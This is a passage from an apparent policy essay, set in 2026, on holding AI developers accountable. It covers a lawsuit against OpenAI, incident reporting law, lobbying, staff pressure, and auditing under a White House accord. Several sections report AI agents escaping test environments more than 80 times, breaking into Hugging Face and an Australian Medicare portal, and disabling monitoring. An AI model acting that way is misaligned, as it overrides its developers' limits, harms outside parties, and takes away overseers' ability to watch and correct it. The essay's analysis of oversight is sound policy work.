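| OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI acknowledges it |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | The state says OpenAI admitted this to investigators |
| OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs in the weeks before | Alleged by the state |
| OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards | Alleged by the state |
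| OpenAI obstructed the investigation | Alleged by the state; OpenAI says it has engaged constructively |
| OpenAI broke SB 53 by not publishing risk tiers | Alleged by the Midas Project; OpenAI says it complies |

The number of incidents may matter most. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27. If both counts cover the same kind of event, the public had heard about roughly one in three. But they may not, because an agent that escapes a test without affecting anything outside the company might count as a loss of control but not seem worth announcing.

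The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is true, OpenAI controlled the signal much as DuPont did. But a complaint gives only one side, and a company facing a lawsuit has ordinary legal reasons to hand over as little as it can.

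### What the lawsuit could change

The state is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's company and the foundation connected with it. The total could be trivial for OpenAI or very large, depending on what the judge counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000. But when California sued Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, the courts counted individual misleading communications, and an appeals court upheld a penalty of $302 million in 2022.

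The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and wants court orders requiring the company to change its practices. Such an order could do more than a fine, since the pigment plant's owner can pay $15 million and keep polluting. If a judge orders a company to isolate its tests, the judge can punish the company for each test that breaks the order.

OpenAI has already changed some of its practices. In an August report, it said it was isolating its test environments better, tightening internet access and adding monitoring. No government had penalised it by then. The agents had compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems, so the company had its own reasons to act. The discovery that agents could disable monitoring suggests the problem was not yet solved.

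OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that California's lawsuit appears to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's. The complaint about unequal treatment is for a court to weigh, but it also raises a practical problem because most of the evidence about these incidents comes from the developers.

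Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a developer D in lawsuits and lost business. If it stays quiet, there is a probability q that outsiders find out anyway, and it then pays D plus a penalty H for having hidden the incident. Disclosure is cheaper only if

D < q × (D + H),

which means that

H > D × (1 − q) / q.

If disclosing an incident costs a developer $30 million and outsiders would discover a hidden one 20% of the time, the penalty for hiding it must exceed $120 million to make disclosure cheaper. SB 53's maximum fine for failing to report is $1 million, so with the same chance of discovery, a developer that cares only about money would report an incident only if doing so cost less than $250,000. This is a good argument for keeping reports to the state confidential, since a confidential report costs the developer much less than a public one.

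A lawsuit against a company that disclosed an incident raises the penalty other developers expect for disclosing (D). American aviation regulators eased the same problem by promising leniency to pilots who report. California, however, is suing OpenAI over alleged recklessness and misleading statements as well as the breach. If the court punishes OpenAI specifically for withholding incidents, it will also raise the expected penalty for hiding them (H), and other developers may conclude that partial disclosure is the most dangerous choice.

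California moved quickly by the standards of earlier cases, suing less than four months after OpenAI's announcement. German prosecutors took nearly three years to fine Volkswagen after it confessed. At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and other users. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers.

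California sued OpenAI even though it is an important company in the state, which is evidence against a strong version of the dominance view. The suit is weaker evidence about harms that nobody is watching, because the Hugging Face breach was in the news for months and an elected attorney general had little to lose by pursuing it.

### The Medicare breach

A second breach involving OpenAI shows how late a signal can arrive when the victim does not notice the breach. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an agent inside OpenAI that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

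Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the following weeks from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
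| 11 September | Services Australia finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Its staff confirm that the portal was vulnerable | 88 |

OpenAI seems to have been unaware of the breach for at most 54 of the 83 days before the email. It found the breach while reviewing billions of past runs of its agents, and the breach might otherwise never have been discovered. The ignorance view explains this part of the delay well.

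OpenAI knew about the breach at least 29 days before Services Australia did. The delay may be innocent, since a team that had just searched billions of runs could have had many incidents to check, but the agency needed the information to secure its portal. Under a rule like SB 53's, which allows 15 days to report after discovery, the email would have come two weeks sooner if the rule had covered the breach.

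The Australian government lost time as well. OpenAI wrote to an address meant for tips from the public, and the message sat there for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of the breach nine days after the email. The government was slow because it had not prepared for an AI developer to report that its software had broken in, not because anyone was still obstructing officials.

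The breach was the first of its kind in Australia. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by its agencies, and it plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. Of the five steps, noticing and attribution are complete, though both depended on OpenAI, and the later steps have barely begun. Australia's response could improve how future breaches are handled, but it put little direct pressure on OpenAI over this one.

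Hugging Face could have identified an intruder even if OpenAI had never looked. But in the Medicare case, Services Australia had not detected the agent in nearly three months, so the chance of detection depended almost entirely on whether OpenAI searched its own records and chose to share what it found.

### Europe's larger fines

The European Union's AI Act allows larger fines than California's SB 53. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission, which can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to $600 million, 600 times the most that SB 53 allows for one violation.

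On 2 August 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face breach, the Commission gained the power to impose these fines. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The European rule is therefore broader than California's, but it still may not cover every incident that should be reported.

A few months is too short to tell how willing the Commission is to use its new power. Under a different law, which governs online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X and took almost two years to fine it €120 million, in December 2025. That fine was small for a company of X's importance, so AI developers may also face fines well below the legal maximum.

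### Lobbying, elections and quieter influence

AI developers are spending more to influence the people who write these rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying the US federal government in the third quarter of 2026, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). That was 22% more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

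These figures measure effort, not what the companies wanted or whether they got it. At least 99 AI bills were before Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harm from the technology. Nvidia also has a large stake in whether the government lets it sell chips abroad, an issue that has little to do with the safety of AI models. POGO notes that companies differ on regulation and that some favour more oversight.

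Election spending has been larger. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light national rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety bill. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

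Those two sums alone are more than three times what the three companies had spent on federal lobbying since 2024. Because a campaign against one legislator is public, it can also influence legislators who never meet a lobbyist. De Chiara and Schwarz made the same point about hiring former regulators.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic's donation is an exception, though the other side started with about five times as much money. The imbalance resembles Stigler's oil quota, except that developers disagree in public about the rules they want, so a legislator who supports regulation can at least find a wealthy ally.

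Money is only one channel through which companies influence policy. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry might capture American regulation. They asked which outcomes would count as capture, which companies were influencing policy, and how. They counted how many interviews mentioned each channel.

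| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Shaping which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and similar direct persuasion | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing research, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials and the public learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from officials' deference to prestigious people | 7 |
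| Media capture | Influencing press coverage | 7 |

The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasised some goals at the expense of others. Their answers help identify which channels of influence to investigate, but do not show how strong each one is, because an expert can name a channel that rarely changes anything. The seventeen experts all work on AI policy and may share the same assumptions, and they were interviewed before any American state had a law like SB 53.

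The events in California nevertheless fit several of these channels. Trade groups used advocacy to narrow SB 53. OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident is a mild form of agenda-setting, since lawmakers who start from its wording may never discuss incidents that stay inside a company. If the attorney general is right about the withheld records, withholding them would be information management. Money would matter least in this last case, because a developer can withhold records without lobbying anyone.

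### Why developers ask for regulation

OpenAI's request in August was not unusual. On 14 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for federal regulation and for government help in arranging a treaty with China to slow AI development. The same day, Fortune published the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI was not following the law that already applied to it.

Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) gives both common interpretations of AI companies' appeals for regulation. It quotes the journalists Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen, who treat the appeals as sincere and say developers "don't trust themselves, or each other" to control the technology in an unregulated race. It then suggests that the companies may just want to protect their position and keep out new competitors.

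Even a selfish company could have economic reasons to sincerely want regulation. A developer that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, but it would be at much less of a disadvantage under a law that slowed everyone. It could therefore want a law that requires what it will not do voluntarily. A company that fears a disaster caused by a rival would also want that rival supervised.

On the protective reading, which follows Stigler, safety rules can shield large developers from new competitors. If a rule cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while a newcomer with $100 million would spend 20%. The large company could gain more than it spent if the rule kept a few newcomers out of the market.

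SB 53 is a poor way to block newcomers, because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. Lawmakers raised that threshold from $100 million while the bill was under discussion. The law could still protect large developers from stricter laws, because it prevents Californian cities and counties from adopting their own rules on catastrophic risk from these companies. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI may have expected a tougher state law anyway and preferred to help write it.

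Observers could better distinguish these motives by looking at which rules a developer supports when the details would burden it. A sincere developer should accept rules that burden it more than its competitors and favour exemptions for companies too small to be dangerous, while a protective one should resist both. OpenAI's proposal partly meets this test, since it would cover the kind of failure OpenAI had just had. But Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar failures, so the rule would have burdened these rivals too.

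Records of private lobbying would be even better evidence. American disclosure forms list how much a company spent and which issues it raised, but not which side it took. Draft amendments and correspondence with officials would show whether a company that asks for regulation in public is weakening it in private. The Australian emails became public because Senator Fatima Payman asked for them, and legislators elsewhere could do the same.

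A developer can also act before anyone forces it to. OpenAI could publish risk tiers for its models without a new law, or describe the incidents it has reportedly admitted only to investigators. Doing so would burden OpenAI but not its competitors, so it would be hard to explain as an attempt to block them. A refusal would be more ambiguous, because a company in a lawsuit may stay silent on its lawyers' advice even if it sincerely wants stricter rules.

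## Whether AI developers will stop depending on others

Besides a regulator's tolerance, an AI developer needs researchers, money, computing power and customers. On the dependence view, anyone who controls one of these can push the developer to behave better. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff and investors showed how strong that pressure can be, but they used it against the company's own board.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

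OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. By 2023 a for-profit subsidiary did most of its work. Microsoft owned 49% of that subsidiary, but the nonprofit's board controlled it and had a duty to the mission rather than to investors. Few companies have an internal overseer with that much formal independence.

On Friday 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By the next day, investors were campaigning to bring him back, according to Fortune (2023). *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* recounts that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, resigned along with three senior researchers, and that Microsoft's chief executive announced he had hired all of them and Altman too. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported that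 by Monday afternoon more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had promised them all jobs.

Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Refusing to reinstate him might not have slowed the work, because about 700 employees would have continued it at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no say, leaving the directors in control of a company of about 70 people.

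The staff had an alternative and could act together, but they did not know why the board had acted. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes a meeting at which executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, and said they would quit otherwise. The board might have kept more of the staff on its side if it had published its evidence. Many employees also owned shares that would have lost most of their value if OpenAI had collapsed.

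*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, so the staff were not overruling a decision about safety. But every later board knows that they could have overruled one in the same way.

### What staff have done since

Employees who leave a company can usually describe what they saw there. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, expected to give up about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed by the terms and that the company had never taken back such shares from anyone. Within days OpenAI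 dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

For an engineer with $2 million in vested shares, the threat worked like a $2 million fine for speaking, while California can fine a developer only $1 million for breaking SB 53. Outsiders also could not count the warnings that the agreements had suppressed, because the people who could have reported them had promised to stay silent.

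Staff have spoken more openly since then. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The staff were partly speaking alongside management, since Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They addressed the government on the grounds that no developer could slow down alone without falling behind.

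Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two senior colleagues who stayed at the company publicly backed parts of his warning. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The article also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated their models' break-ins, partly in response to staff concern. This suggests that speaking up had some effect, although OpenAI had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

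Speaking to outsiders may still be risky. That autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny breaking the company's norms and say that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. Dent (2026) reported on the letter on 9 October in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, one as the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator.

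The letter gives only one side of the dispute. But even if OpenAI had good grounds, employees who can't tell which conversations with an outside evaluator might cost them their jobs will probably talk to evaluators less. The letter ends with a slogan that staff posted in 2023, that OpenAI is nothing without its people. Seven hundred people leaving at once could have emptied the company then, but OpenAI can replace three people much more easily.

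### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control over its business. The plan could go ahead only if the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, did not object. This gave them the kind of power over OpenAI that a discharge licence gives the state over the pigment plant.

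Unlike customers and lenders, the attorneys general of Delaware and California also had a formal duty to outsiders. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". After both offices intervened, OpenAI dropped its original plan. In October 2025 it made the business a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public mission alongside profit, and left the nonprofit in control. The conditions appear in the Delaware announcement and in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

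| Condition | Possible weakness |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints all the company's directors and can remove them | Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board |
| On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' money | The directors may dispute what counts as a safety issue |
| The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds allow | The committee depends on the company for most of its information |
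| California gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control or mission | The memorandum gives California time to object but no explicit veto |

A year later, two of the nonprofit's 11 directors served only on its board, the minimum the agreement allowed, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign page critical of OpenAI. One of them, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A company that wanted a compliant overseer would have been unlikely to choose him, but the other ten directors can outvote him.

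When the terms were announced, a critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The safety committee would test that claim if it blocked a release worth billions of dollars. Staff could again threaten to leave, and Microsoft would still be a credible destination because it keeps rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until an outside check confirms that OpenAI's models have reached human-level general intelligence, whichever comes first (Fortune, 2025). But this time the directors could point to a binding agreement, and California could ask a court to enforce it.

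The attorneys general had the most power before they approved the deal. California also wanted OpenAI to stay in the state. The memorandum commits the company to keeping its headquarters there, and Attorney General Rob Bonta listed this among the concessions he had won. An official who wants a company to stay has a reason not to push it too hard, as Lindblom would have predicted, but Bonta still sued OpenAI a year later.

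### Investors, suppliers and customers

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, but its new shareholders have little say in how it operates. Stokel-Walker reports that the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A trust, designed to have five members with no financial stake in the company, can appoint four of the seven directors. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule that trust. Shareholders can sell their shares but cannot outvote the founders, which protects the founders both from investors who want faster releases and from those who want more caution.

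Anthropic will still need customers or new investors to supply most of the money it has committed to spend on computing. By Mowshowitz's figures, it had $131 billion on hand, roughly a sixth of the approximately $800 billion it had committed. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

Fixed computing bills make losing customers more costly for a developer. Suppose a developer has $60 billion in annual sales, owes $45 billion for computing and spends $5 billion on everything else, leaving a profit of $10 billion. If customers who account for a tenth of its sales leave, its profit falls by $6 billion, or 60%. If its computing bill had shrunk in proportion to sales, its profit would have fallen by only 15%.

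Customers may also care more about some of AI's harms to outsiders than a toymaker cares about a polluted river. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computer might also break into a customer's, so a hospital or bank has a selfish reason to worry about the Hugging Face breach. This reason disappears when the customer wants the harmful behaviour, as when a fraudster asks a model to write convincing emails.

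Suppliers have even more direct control. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes an agreement under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* said that Anthropic cannot sell its product without the computing capacity. SpaceX could therefore do more damage by cancelling than California could with hundreds of fines under SB 53.

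No supplier is publicly known to have used this power to make a developer safer. Suppliers earn more when developers train and run bigger models, so they have little reason to ask them to scale back. SpaceX and Google, which both supply Anthropic, also develop competing models. Either might want Anthropic to slow down, but not in order to protect outsiders.

Developers can also buy from several suppliers. In OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply the company's cloud computing, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of it from Microsoft. OpenAI's total need for computing grew, but it could now buy from other suppliers.

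### When the customer wants fewer safeguards

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the clearest recent case of a customer withdrawing its business from a developer over safeguards. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

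When negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude by the military and, in Pentagon work, by defence contractors. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August 2026 a judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

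The Pentagon argued that existing laws and military policies covered Anthropic's concerns. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting limits on military use, as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports. But OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

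A powerful customer can therefore punish a developer for keeping a safeguard as easily as for lacking one. The contract was worth less than 0.2% of the cash Anthropic held by the autumn of 2026, so the company could afford to lose it, although the wider restrictions may have cost it more. A developer that relied on the Pentagon for half its income would have found it much harder to refuse. Anthropic's lower dependence on the Pentagon helped it keep a limit that it regarded as protecting outsiders.

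The government needed Anthropic as well. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that in May, while government lawyers were defending the designation, the administration was trying to work out how to use Anthropic's most powerful model, Mythos, against cyber threats.

### The comparison with oil

So far, AI developers have depended on people to do the work and pay for the product. In The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 essay series, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that advanced AI could end such dependence for both governments and companies. They compare AI to oil in a *rentier state*, a country whose government gets most of its income from a natural resource instead of from taxing its citizens' work.

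1. Governments and companies invest in people because people bring in money or can threaten their hold on power.
2. AI will eventually do most work better and more cheaply than people.
3. Governments and companies will then earn their money from AI, so schools, wages and public services will no longer bring a return.
4. Where rulers have lived on oil or minerals, they have often neglected their citizens.
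5. Governments and companies that live on AI will therefore tend to neglect people too, and people will have little left to bargain with.

Step 4 is the one that can be tested against history, and the evidence for it is mixed even in Drago and Laine's own account. They quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. In the 1970s, when both countries were desperately poor, an autocrat came to power in each and ruled for decades. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

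Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they fear a revolt, as Oman's did. But Norway shared its oil money because it was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. Drago and Laine think AI would make revolts easier to detect and suppress, so they put more hope in democratic institutions and in keeping people economically useful.

Other researchers doubt that oil harms democracy at all. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected to studies that compare oil states with other countries at a single point in time. An older problem may explain both a country's dictatorship and its reliance on oil. For example, a weak state may have had nothing else to sell. Haber and Menaldo instead followed the same countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on resources did not make them less democratic.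 If anything, it made them slightly more democratic. Venezuela, for example, became a democracy in 1958, when it was already a major oil exporter.

Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies kept much of the profit until governments took control of their oil industries in the 1970s. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, they found that oil did hold back democracy after about 1980. The dispute is not settled, but their reply implies that oil frees a government from depending on its citizens only when the government collects the money.

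Private companies collect AI revenue first, so a government that wanted to live on it would have to tax those companies or take them over. If three developers provided half of its tax revenue, the government might need its citizens less, but it would need the developers more and would hesitate to punish them. The oil comparison may therefore be more useful for understanding how AI developers could come to dominate governments than how governments could do without their citizens.

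Most governments are far from this. Drago and Laine report that taxes on all companies provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provided about 75% in Saudi Arabia. Tracking the share from company taxes as AI companies grow is one way to check their prediction. Norway's example suggests that rules and institutions work best if they are in place before the money arrives.

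### Losing influence without a takeover

Drago and Laine describe powerful people who stop needing everyone else. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the powerful could lose control too, even if nobody plans it and no AI system seizes power.

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
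3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike achieves nothing if the employer no longer needs the strikers.
4. Some of these systems already reward harmful behaviour, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. A loss of influence in one system spreads to the others, because companies can turn wealth into political power and use that power to get richer.
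6. People could therefore lose control of all these systems at once, perhaps for good.

This argument relies heavily on competition. Suppose a bank's directors insist that a person approve every large loan, which takes two days. A rival lets AI approve loans in a minute and takes most of the business. The directors then have to copy the rival or watch their bank shrink, even if they would all have preferred that people approve loans at every bank.

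Kulveit and colleagues point out that workers have received around 60% of US national income for more than a century. That stability makes the argument hard to test, because no modern economy has yet run without human work. Past machines took over some tasks and left others to people, and the argument depends on AI being different. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI will keep progressing without interruption. A war, a chip shortage or a political backlash could interrupt that progress and give people time to respond.

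In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will have its effects slowly even without an interruption, because new methods spread only as fast as organisations can change how they work. With electricity, that took decades. They also expect people to spend more time supervising AI, so human work would change instead of disappearing. If they are right, voters and unions will have years to react to each step. But their argument is weakest for AI developers, which know the technology best and adopt it first. OpenAI's researchers could lose their bargaining power long before nurses or electricians do.

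### Whether developers still need their researchers

AI already writes most of the code at the leading developers, but people still do some essential parts of the research. In the autumn of 2026, researchers still had to give AI ideas and point it in the right direction, according to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese essay about interviews with eight former employees of AI developers.

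The share of work that AI does is a poor guide to how much power the remaining staff have. Suppose AI can do nine of the ten steps in a research project. If the people who do the tenth step walk out and nobody can replace them, the company loses the whole project, not a tenth of it. Their power lasts until AI can do the last step, then disappears almost at once. In the meantime, a developer might need 50 people where it once needed 700. Fifty people can organise more easily, but the company can also choose them for their loyalty and pay them extremely well.

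That last step may not take long. Christiano cites OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. His own estimate ranges from several months to several years. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic has made this automation the core of its business plan because it expects to lose to its rivals without it. If OpenAI is right, its researchers could lose most of their power in less time than German prosecutors took to fine Volkswagen.

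Outsiders would also learn less from employees, who can report only what they see and would see less if agents did the work. Agents leave records of their work, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching such records. But the company owns the records and decides who may read them, whereas a researcher who resigns still knows what she saw.

### Who holds what developers will need

AI developers still depend on others for computing power, electricity and capital. They need more of all three than they did in 2023, and governments can withhold some of what they need. A data centre is a large building that needs a power line, and officials can refuse to connect it or order it to shut down. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government will use its power over a developer when it cares enough about the outcome.

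| What a developer needs | How the need is changing | What those who control it mostly want |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Likely to shrink as AI does more research | Good pay and interesting work, and for some of them safety |
| Any single cloud supplier | Shrinking at OpenAI since 2025 | Sales |
| Computing power and electricity overall | Growing | Sales |
| Capital | Growing | Profit |
| Customers | Growing with fixed computing bills | A cheap model that works and does not harm them |
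| Government approval and contracts | Probably growing | Security, jobs and sometimes public safety |

AI developers' need for employees seems most likely to shrink. That need gives power to the people who know most about the dangers, some of whom care enough about outsiders to resign. Most of the growing needs give power to companies and investors that lose little when a developer harms a stranger, unless a court makes the developer pay. Governments are the main exception. Attorneys general can act for the public, as they did in 2025, but a defence department may want fewer limits, and a state that relies on a developer's taxes may want to leave it alone.

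People who live near a proposed data centre may also gain some influence over AI developers, who need sites and electricity. Local opponents of data centres were among the early campaigners for slowing AI down, according to Axios. But their main concern may be their electricity bills rather than how the models affect people elsewhere, and a developer that one town rejects can try another.

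## Which forms of oversight suit AI developers

A town can block a data centre without learning how the models run there would have behaved. AI developers hold most of that information in their own records. Overseers could get it through auditors, compulsory reports, employees or lawsuits, but a developer that wants to avoid correction can try to weaken any of these.

### The auditors that six companies promised to hire

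On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is his administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, partly to stop them from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

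SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

| Question | Answer under the accord |
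|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | The company |
| Who can dismiss it? | The company, unless their contract prevents this |
| What may it see? | Whatever the company agrees to show it |
| Who receives its report? | A committee of the company's board |

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then audit them, or accept a contract that leaves out the biggest risks. Desai's own company sells such audits and would probably benefit from strict qualifications, but others without that interest have made similar criticisms. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that companies remain free to define the scope and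 scale of their own oversight. The gap dates back to at least July 2023, when seven companies made safety pledges at the White House that, O'Brien and Miller reported, didn't specify who would audit the technology.

Without rules, careful auditors may lose business to careless ones, as an auditor warns in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). Suppose a thorough audit costs $4 million, a superficial one costs $500,000, and both satisfy the accord. A developer that wants only to comply will buy the superficial one.

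An auditor also has to consider whether the client will renew its contract. In Dyck, Morse and Zingales's study of whistleblowers, auditors who exposed a fraud were about 35 percentage points more likely than others to lose the client. If an auditor earns a profit of $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for ten years, that extra risk lowers its expected profit by about $3.5 million. The auditor may still report honestly to protect its reputation with other clients, but only if someone is likely to discover what it left out.

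In the Gujarat experiment, plants polluted less when someone else chose and paid their auditors, but the auditors reported to a regulator that could close the plants. Under the accord, the reports go to directors. This may be enough if the directors don't know about a problem and would want to fix it. Such an audit helps with noticing, the first step of correction, but it doesn't increase the penalty if the directors already know and prefer to carry on.

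### What a stronger audit would need

A fuller proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), appeared eight months before the accord. It calls for auditors to examine the whole organisation, have deep and timely access to information, and keep checking as risks change. It also sets out several levels of assurance to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves, and discusses alternatives to having the audited company pay for the audit.

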